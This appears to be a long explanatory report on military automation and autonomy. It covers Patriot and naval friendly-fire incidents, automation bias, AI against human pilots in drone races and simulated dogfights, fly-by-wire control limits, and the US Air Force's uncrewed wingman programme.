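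The Defense Science Board criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But those two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects that Patriots engaged, counting the phantom missile and the F/A-18 as one. If there had been 900 enemy missiles and the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. When real threats are rare, a system that makes very few mistakes can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

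Identification signals failed as well. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado, and it listed the battery's missing Mode 1 codes as a contributing factor. Those codes may not have helped, though, because the board thought the Tornado most likely failed to reply because of a power failure, which could have disabled both modes.

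Poor communication links between units left batteries dependent on their own radar. The British board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. On 2 April, the director's order reached the batteries, but he did not know which mode they were in.

Training made crews less likely to question what they saw. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. The US Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills". According to Hawley, after the 1991 war the army had cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

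### What happens to people who only monitor

Hawley reports that misplaced trust in the automation was a major contributor to the shootdowns. Such trust, called automation bias, can lead people to overlook events the machine fails to report or to follow its advice when it is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to point out an event, people using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for people without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments showed that it was wrong.

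The participants in that experiment could have checked the instruments, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less to check against, because the symbol, the track and the missing IFF reply all came through the same battery. Automation bias probably explains why the crew did not doubt the symbol, but even a more sceptical crew would have needed another source of information to check it.

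Long quiet periods make supervision harder. In an email to the Army Research Laboratory, Major General Michael Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch closely for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Drivers who supervise automated cars have the same difficulty. When something goes wrong, operators are slow to notice and must work out what is happening before they can act, which takes up part of the single minute in Vane's example.

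People may also lose skills they no longer use. Recent evidence comes from doctors who use software that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

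Those doctors were still examining patients regularly, but most Patriot crews probably had little or no experience of a real engagement, since about 60 batteries faced nine enemy missiles in the 2003 war. Simulators can help, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations where a person most needs to step in are the hardest to simulate.

Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. Twelve years later he gave it to the officer who had led the army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the inquiry team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

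### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. A battery often cannot get that permission in time when a ballistic missile is coming, and in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived and the batteries did not fire again during the campaign, so there is no way to tell whether the rule would have prevented another error or let a missile through. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

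The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews test their IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

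According to Hawley, the army added checks to the process for deciding to fire and accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Instructors now cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach soldiers to question the computer's classification. But the army did not make training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors also continued in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

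Hawley thinks automatic firing is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because operators who insist on controlling every step could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn gradually, from experience, when they can trust the system, and to practise on difficult cases.

### Vincennes and Gettysburg

People decided to fire when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

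In the Patriot cases, the computer gave its operators wrong information. On the USS Vincennes, the Aegis system had the correct information, but the crew wrongly told the captain that the aircraft was descending. The software may still have contributed to that error, since a crew under pressure can easily misread a poor display. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, covers both Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns.

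The captain of USS Gettysburg also made the decision to fire on the two American jets in December 2024. The cruiser was responsible for its carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected.

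Several sources of information about friendly aircraft then failed or became less reliable. Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The people on watch did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was faulty. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier and that the crew labelled the two returning jets "unknown".

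The ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. They fired at both jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. Investigators blamed the captain's decision, which they judged wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. A navy statement quoted by Janes mentions a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which suggests nobody challenged him strongly enough.

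The navy relieved the captain of command. It told reporters that it had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem turned out to affect ships across the fleet, so replacing the captain alone would not have removed the danger.

### Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data also listed all three as friendly-fire losses.

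The term "air defences" may be misleading here, because the suspect is a fighter pilot. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. In a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile*, an American official said a single pilot had fired three missiles. The incident came shortly after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. A second official said ground-based defences might also have played a part, and Janes describes the single-fighter account as uncorroborated.

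If that account is correct, the incident resembles Vincennes and Gettysburg more than the Patriot shootdowns. But none of these reports describes what the pilot saw or how long he had to decide, so the incident is not yet evidence on whether more time would have helped.

### Would a longer veto window have prevented the errors?

The British board concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The delay would probably have saved the aircraft even if the crew had not found the mistake themselves.

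More time before launch would have been less useful on 2 April, because the tactical director did not realise that his order would cause a launch and so had no reason to stop one. A display showing which batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready might have helped more. Extra time after the launch could have helped if somebody had recognised that the track was false.

The captain of the Vincennes had more than three times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Another minute would have helped only if someone had used it to recheck the aircraft's altitude. The crew of the Gettysburg needed to learn that their identification equipment was not working and that friendly jets were still in the air. A short delay might have let a warning reach them before the first shot, though TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

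Waiting is also dangerous when the threat is real. An anti-radiation missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 18 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. If the symbol had been correct, the delay that would have spared the Tornado could have killed the Patriot crew, and they had no reliable way to tell whether it was correct.

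## Artificial pilots against human pilots in drone races and dogfights

The crews of Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries supervise fast machines, while human pilots in drone races and mock dogfights compete against them, often in the same kind of aircraft. The machines have won most of these contests. But human champions still win some races, and the machines' most one-sided victories came when they had better information than their human opponents.

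### Swift against three champions

Racing drones are small aircraft with four propellers that fly through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 kilometres an hour or more. A human pilot stays on the ground and wears a headset showing the view from the drone's camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three champions: Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. The track was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the champions had a week to practise on it. The first drone to complete three laps won.

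To steer, Swift first estimates the drone's position and movement from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors add up, so this estimate drifts. To correct it, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, and the software compares them with a stored map of the track to get another estimate of where the drone is. A Kalman filter, which combines uncertain measurements, merges the two estimates. A second, smaller network turns the result into commands for thrust and rotation, the same commands that human pilots give.

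The researchers trained the steering network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a numerical reward. In a simulator, the network earned rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view. Networks trained only in simulation fly poorly on real hardware, so the researchers recorded real flights with motion-capture cameras around the hall, which tracked the drone precisely. They used the recordings to make the simulator more realistic and then trained the network further. During the races, Swift used only its own sensors and computer.

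Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert human pilots take 220 milliseconds on average. A drone flying at 22 metres a second covers 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift could also use its inertial sensor, whereas pilots on the ground cannot feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had better cameras, which took 120 images a second against Swift's 30.

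Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots, beating Vanover in 5 of 9, Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Schaepper in 6 of 9. A fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that Swift was the better racer. Its fastest race, half a second quicker than the best human one, is stronger evidence. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower.

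The human champions could compete despite a delay more than five times as long as the artificial pilot's, probably because they knew the course. A pilot who knows where the next gate is can begin the turn early, so the delay matters mainly when something unexpected happens.

### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers had tuned it with precise measurements from the track where it raced. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition that prevented such tuning. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and banned external tracking. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor.

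A team from Delft University of Technology won the knockout contest between people and machines. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's drone, in which a small neural network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and both human opponents failed to finish. Neither drone finished the final, but the Delft team took the title. Two other autonomous drones failed to finish and lost to human pilots.

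The human pilots who completed a heat took 19 to 24 seconds. They may be able to fly faster, since a pilot whose opponent has crashed has no reason to hurry. The Delft drone was clearly fast, but crashes decided most of the heats.

Flying faster also made the Delft drone less reliable. The team trained several networks and named each after its approximate best finishing time in seconds. M17 completed five of seven flights. The slower M23 completed 88 per cent of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development work or hardware. None of the networks could detect other drones. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into one it was about to lap and came third.

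At the next championship, in January 2026, Minchan Kim, a world champion pilot from South Korea, beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. The institute's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. Kim often let the drone lead early in a heat and flew cleanly behind it, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the deciding heat, the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said Kim's ability to recover after a fall made the difference. She said unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by a nearby drone could also disrupt the autonomous drone.

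Kim had already flown against the institute's drone in tests that Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues describe in *On Your Own* (2025). He flew a copy of it, with lead added to match its weight. In a hall with motion capture, the autonomous drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using only its own sensors, and Kim averaged 4.71, but his best lap was faster, at 3.84 seconds against 4.40. In a hangar without motion capture, Kim was ahead on both measures, averaging 5.80 seconds against 6.02. The autonomous drone crashed four times there, three times after colliding with Kim's drone. Kim recovered from two of those collisions and kept flying.

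*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the April 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. AlphaGo was the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The comparison looks premature, because Kim had beaten the next championship's fastest autonomous drone four weeks before the article appeared. A race also shows little about fighting, since racers try to finish first rather than destroy each other's drones.

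### Racing drones that can take account of opponents

Swift flew the same way whether it was ahead, behind or about to hit its opponent. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by training a network against a varied group of simulated opponents. The network received the position and speed of every other drone, and learned to block opponents, avoid the air they disturbed and give way when overtaking was unsafe.

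The researchers then raced it against Schaepper, one of Swift's earlier opponents. Flying alone, Schaepper completed all ten trials without a crash. In five one-on-one races, he covered an average of 53 per cent of the distance before crashing, while the autonomous drone finished every time. In four races against three autonomous drones, he averaged 58 per cent of the distance and they averaged 92 per cent. He was usually behind, and the researchers saw him take increasing risks to catch up.

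These results are more decisive than Swift's, but the contest was less equal. Motion capture gave the autonomous drones the exact position of every racer, while Schaepper had only his camera view. Bosello and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much such tracking helps. Their drone averaged 4.44 seconds a lap with motion capture, about 5 per cent faster than with its own sensors. Schaepper was the only person in Geles and colleagues' races, so the crashes may also reflect how he handles pressure.

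### AlphaDogfight

In a dogfight, two aircraft within sight of each other each try to get into a position to shoot. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test how well software could dogfight in a simulator. Eight teams took part. At the final event, on 20 August 2020, a program called Falco fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco, built by the small company Heron Systems, won 5–0. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

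The result did not depend on one exceptional program. Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second to Falco, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the air force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe that program and the rules of the simulation. Each side flew a simulated F-16. Instead of firing a gun, an aircraft caused damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone extending from its nose. The cone was 2 degrees wide and covered distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. Inside it, the damage per second was:

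D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Here d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. The rate was 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet, where the cone was about 60 feet across, slightly more than the length of an F-16. A pilot therefore had to point the aircraft to within a degree of the opponent and hold it there while both aircraft manoeuvred.

The programs had much better information than Banger. The simulator gave them the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, while he had to find his opponent by looking around in a virtual-reality headset.

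Banger also had to overcome his training. In practice fights, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take certain head-on shots, but Falco had no such limits. Banger told Aviation Week's *DARPA* that he might be uncomfortable flying where he could hit something, "and the AI would exploit that".

Banger could adapt between rounds, but the organisers did not let the programs learn during the event. He survived longer in each round. In the last round he took the fight down to the minimum altitude, which Heron's programs had often flown below in earlier trials. Falco stayed above it and won. Five short rounds gave Banger little chance to find a weakness, so the score does not show how he would have done after weeks of practice against the same program.

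### The X-62A and later flights

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. On its first AI-controlled flights, against simulated opponents, the software behaved somewhat differently from how it had in simulation, according to DARPA (2023). Later in 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE*, the page for the programme that ran these flights and AlphaDogfight, describes the dogfights as the first such tests in the air.

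Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The switch would have been of little use in the closest passes. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports passes at 1,200 miles an hour, and SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have needed at least half of that time to choose a response, and the aircraft would still have needed time to change course.

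The air force would not say who won, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. SlashGear reports that the air force considered the software about even with the human pilot. Without a score or the rules of each fight, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the software's advantage in AlphaDogfight carried over to real aircraft. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who manages the programme, said the programme's main purpose was to build trust in artificial intelligence, not to win dogfights.

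Artificial pilots have since flown other aircraft. In June 2025, the Swedish company Saab announced the first test flights of an artificial pilot called Centaur. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that artificial intelligence had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a special kit. A human pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. The announcement reports no fights against human pilots.

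### Delay, control and risk

A shorter delay helped the machines, but they did not need to act at the highest possible rate. Falco changed its commands about ten times a second, or once every 100 milliseconds, according to its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* credits it with adjustments on a "nanosecond level". Bell believed that many rival programs changed their commands 50 times a second, the rate Pope and colleagues give for Lockheed Martin's program. Falco could still respond sooner than a person, but its victories over other programs must have had a cause other than speed.

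Bell thought smooth control gave Falco its advantage. Falco had to plan its path about three seconds ahead to keep an opponent inside the narrow cone where it could do damage. Programs with less steady aim lost the target for fractions of a second, during which Falco did damage and they did not.

Precise control mattered in racing as well. Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead in the fastest race, so the rest must have come from its flying. It made tighter turns and kept its motors closer to their limits. The drone in Bosello and colleagues' hangar was slower than Kim but far more consistent. Its lap times typically varied by 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 for his.

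Either the machine or the human pilot can take more risks. Falco attacked head-on at distances that pilots learn to avoid, and in AlphaDogfight it lost nothing by doing so because a collision would have killed nobody. In Geles and colleagues' races, the human took greater risks than the machine. Developers can change how much risk a program takes by training it differently. The Delft team, for example, trained both fast, fragile networks and slow, reliable ones.

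### Tolerance of acceleration

A hard turn presses a pilot into the seat and drains blood from the head. Engineers measure this load in multiples of normal weight, or g. A trained pilot can endure about 9 g for a short time before losing vision and then consciousness. Software has no such limit, so an aircraft with no one aboard could turn harder.

In a level turn, the wings produce lift equal to n times the aircraft's weight. Part of that lift holds the aircraft up. The rest, which is √(n² − 1) times the weight, pulls it sideways into a circle. The radius is:

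r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

Here v is the speed in metres a second, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and n is the load. The table gives the results for an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, or about 560 miles an hour.

| Load | Turn radius | Time to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 g | 712 metres | 9.0 seconds |
| 12 g | 533 metres | 6.7 seconds |
| 15 g | 426 metres | 5.3 seconds |

The aircraft turning at 12 g reverses direction 2.3 seconds sooner than the one at 9 g, which could decide which aircraft can fire first. A human pilot could fly a circle of the same 533-metre radius at 9 g by slowing to 216 metres a second, but reversing direction would still take 7.7 seconds, and the slower aircraft would have less energy for its next manoeuvre.

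This advantage did not affect the scores above. Racing pilots are on the ground, and Banger sat in a chair that did not move. Falco stayed within the F-16's own limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-16's structure is designed for about 9 g, so removing the pilot would let it hold hard turns for longer but not turn more tightly. Engineers would have to build a stronger aircraft to gain the advantage in the table. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) repeats the claim that simulated F-16s under artificial intelligence can perform manoeuvres no human pilot could withstand, which may be true of long turns at high load.

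### What the contests leave out

The racing drones relied on knowing what their courses would look like. Swift had a map of its track and could fail if the lighting changed. The Delft drone relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas human pilots adapt to new shapes without training. Someone could stop such a drone by moving a gate or changing the lights. Racing rules forbid this, but an opponent in a war would look for such weaknesses.

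The simulated dogfights were simpler still in one respect, because each had only one other aircraft, which was always an enemy. AlphaDogfight therefore left out the task of identifying the object on the screen, which the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 got wrong. The simulator also had no decoys, jamming or false signals. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". He thought machines were still a long way from making the broader decisions involved in managing a battle.

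Pilots also rarely need to dogfight today, because they usually detect opponents by radar and fire missiles from beyond visual range. A missile averaging 1,000 metres a second takes a minute to travel 60 kilometres, and Swift's 180-millisecond advantage over a human pilot is 0.3 per cent of that time. At such distances, good sensors, correct identification and the choice of when to fire matter much more than reaction speed. DARPA's next programme will test software in this kind of combat. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" there.

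### How far a person can compete directly

AlphaDogfight gives the strongest support for the claim that people cannot fight fast machines directly. Human pilots lost all ten rounds when the machine had exact information and winning depended on holding a precise aim for seconds at a time. The result probably applies to other short, close fights in which sensors can track the opponent reliably. It may not apply when the machine must first find its target or when an opponent can deceive it.

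Drone racing does not support the strong form of the claim. Human champions won 10 of 25 races against Swift, and Kim beat a faster drone in 2026. On a known course, a person can make up for slow reactions by anticipating, and can win by staying in the air when the machine crashes. These advantages may not last. The fastest drone in the first autonomous race, in 2016, flew at 0.6 metres a second, and the Delft drone reached 28 metres a second in 2025. Geles and colleagues' results suggest that training can also reduce collisions, although their drones have so far done this only with motion capture.

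Results in one kind of race do not carry over to another. The best autonomous cars at Abu Dhabi's 2024 event were 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though their lap times improved sharply the next season, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026). The only public indication of how autonomous pilots perform in real fighter jets is that the X-62A was about even with its human opponent.

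Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the risky head-on shot for him, an idea air forces are pursuing with uncrewed wingmen. He did not conclude from his defeat that air forces could do without pilots.

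## Uncrewed aircraft directed by fighter pilots

Air forces are now buying uncrewed wingmen that would fly ahead of a fighter and take some of the risks in its pilot's place. The pilot would give them tasks, and software would fly them. These wingmen are intermediary machines. Fighter pilots have relied on a simpler intermediary since the 1970s, the computer that keeps an unstable aircraft under control. This system is called fly-by-wire because the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer instead of moving cables and rods.

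### Why a person cannot balance some aircraft

In a stable aircraft, lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so when a gust raises the nose, the extra lift pushes it down again. If lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, the extra lift raises the nose further. Designers sometimes choose this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and cancels part of the wings' lift (Stein, 2003).

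If nobody corrects it, a small disturbance in an unstable aircraft grows as:

x(t) = x₀ e^(λt)

Here x₀ is the disturbance at the start, t is the time in seconds and λ measures how unstable the aircraft is. The disturbance doubles every 0.693/λ seconds. Now suppose a pilot corrects it in proportion to its size, but responds to what they saw τ seconds ago. The disturbance then changes at the rate:

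dx/dt = λx(t) − kx(t − τ)

The strength of the correction, k, must be larger than λ, or the disturbance outgrows the correction. But a strong correction based on old information pushes the nose past the centre, and the next one pushes it even further the other way. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a λ of 2.5, any k between 2.5 and about 6.3 works. With a λ of 4, k must be between 4 and about 5.5, and with a λ of 5, no value of k works.

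The general condition is λτ < 1. It comes from the borderline case in which the nose keeps swinging up and down by the same amount. If θ is the part of a swing that passes during the delay, measured as an angle, the equation requires tan θ / θ = 1 / (λτ). Between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is larger than θ, so there is a solution only if λτ is below 1. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds therefore cannot control a disturbance that doubles in less than about 0.14 seconds.

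People come close to this limit in experiments. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, asked a person to stabilise a system that grew steadily more unstable until they lost control. Allen and Jex, in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, used the task to monitor four men during three months in a sealed chamber. Each man used a stick to keep a line centred on a screen. The value of λ at which a person loses the line is roughly 1 divided by their delay. In a harder version, the men also had to respond to how fast the line was moving, which took extra mental processing, so they lost control at a lower λ.

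A more sophisticated controller can do better than simple proportional correction, but only up to a limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that no linear controller with fixed settings can cope with every delay from zero to more than 2/λ. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit on λ is therefore 10, compared with 5 for proportional correction. In practice, errors of perception become a problem before λ reaches this limit. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that every controller amplifies such errors by at least e^(λτ) in the worst case.

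The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was too unstable for a pilot to control in some conditions. Grauer gives its instability at several speeds in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. The last two columns of the table show how much a disturbance grows during a person's reaction time and during the 0.025 seconds between the computer's commands.

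| X-29 flight condition | λ (per second) | Doubling time | Growth in 0.2 seconds | Growth in 0.025 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 feet | 1.5 | 0.46 seconds | 35% | 4% |
| Mach 0.7, 20,000 feet | 2.9 | 0.24 seconds | 77% | 7% |
| Mach 0.9, 8,000 feet | 5.1 | 0.14 seconds | 178% | 14% |
| Design point for the controls | 6 | 0.12 seconds | 232% | 16% |

Under the simple rule, a pilot could keep the aircraft stable in the first two conditions but not in the last two. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on the palm. A longer stick is easier to balance because it falls more slowly.

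### What the X-29's computer left to the pilot

The X-29's flight computer ran 80 times a second, alternating between pitch and sideways motion and updating its commands for each 40 times a second. It sensed the aircraft's attitude and speed and kept adjusting the control surfaces (NASA, 2021). At low speed, the position of the pilot's stick set how fast the computer should raise or lower the nose. At higher speeds, the stick position normally set how many g the aircraft should pull. A pilot could ask for a 3 g turn without knowing how the computer would move the small forward wings, the flaps and the tail surfaces to produce it.

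The two X-29s made 374 flights between 1984 and 1992, but with thinner safety margins than the military normally required. Stein blamed the thin margins on the flexing of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer attributes them mainly to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces and to how the control program worked with them, in which case a faster computer would have helped little.

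The X-29's pilot could not take over the balancing if the computer failed, so three identical channels calculated each command, and two good ones could outvote a faulty one. In general, surviving f failures this way takes 2f + 1 channels. Voting does not help if every channel has the same software error, so the aircraft also carried three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws.

Smith and Sarrafian (1986), in *Effect of Time Delay on Flying Qualities*, found that most handling problems in fly-by-wire aircraft came from the delay that the electronics added between the pilot's input and the response. The pilot's commands and the computer's corrections also move the same control surfaces, so the pilot can demand too much of them. In February 1989 a prototype of the Swedish Gripen, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing, leaving the pilot with minor injuries. According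 to press reports that Stein cites, the hardware worked, but the control program became unstable when the surfaces could not move fast enough.

### From flying the aircraft to setting its task

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme puts the person one step further from direct control. Its first two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype), are jets without a cockpit that will accompany fighters such as the F-35. Geekweek's *1000 lojalnych skrzydłowych dla F-35 i F-47. Amerykanie budują potężną flotę* describes them as semi-autonomous, with limited direct control by the pilot. They can scout, point out targets, jam the enemy and carry air-to-air missiles.

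| Decision | X-29 | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the flight is for | People | People |
| Which task to do next | Pilot | Fighter pilot or another operator |
| Which manoeuvre to fly | Pilot | Software, within the task |
| How to move the control surfaces | Computer | Computer |
| Whether to fire a weapon | Not applicable: a research aircraft | Human operator |

A fighter pilot might order two uncrewed wingmen to search an area 50 kilometres ahead. The software would set their heights, spacing and turns. If one detected an aircraft, it would send the track to the pilot, who would decide whether the aircraft was hostile and whether to authorise a missile launch.

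The wingman's software has a less exact goal than the X-29's computer had. That computer corrected errors in pitch, and it could measure every 25 milliseconds whether an error was shrinking. An order such as "search that area" or "protect me" leaves more room for interpretation. A wingman told to protect the fighter might fly every manoeuvre perfectly but head towards a threat and provoke a fight that the pilot wanted to avoid.

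Requiring a pilot to approve each use of weapons takes time, but at long range there may be enough. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by 6 kilometres during a ten-second decision. That may be acceptable if they start 60 kilometres apart, but from 6 kilometres they would meet by the time the pilot decided. A rule requiring human approval would be hardest to keep at such close range, where software has beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights.

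### Tests, orders and costs by autumn 2026

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A followed in October. On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors. The air force says only a human operator will ever have the authority to release a weapon. The target in July existed only as digital data, so the launch and the approval process were tested, but not the harder job of telling an enemy from a friend.

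The air force ordered both types into production in June 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that the contracts also covered the software that works out how to carry out a task. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reports that the air force selected six companies for that work. Two wingmen that look the same may therefore behave differently if their software comes from different companies, and a pilot would need to know which software each one was running.

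The planned number of aircraft has changed repeatedly. The air force once wanted at least 1,000, then cut the first phase to between 100 and 150, and in June aimed for more than 150 by the end of the decade, according to Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the service also wants 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper.

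Estimates of the price differ too. Báo Mới gives an earlier aim of $20 million per aircraft. DonanımHaber's *ABD, 2032’ye kadar 500 otonom savaş uçağı işletecek* gives a target of about a third of the cost of an F-35, or about $30 million, and reports that officials say costs are running lower. Primary Ignition cites a trade estimate of about $4.5 billion to buy the first 150, which is also $30 million each. With development included, the total is $8.9 billion, or $59 million each. For the 2027 fiscal year, the air force requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for further development.

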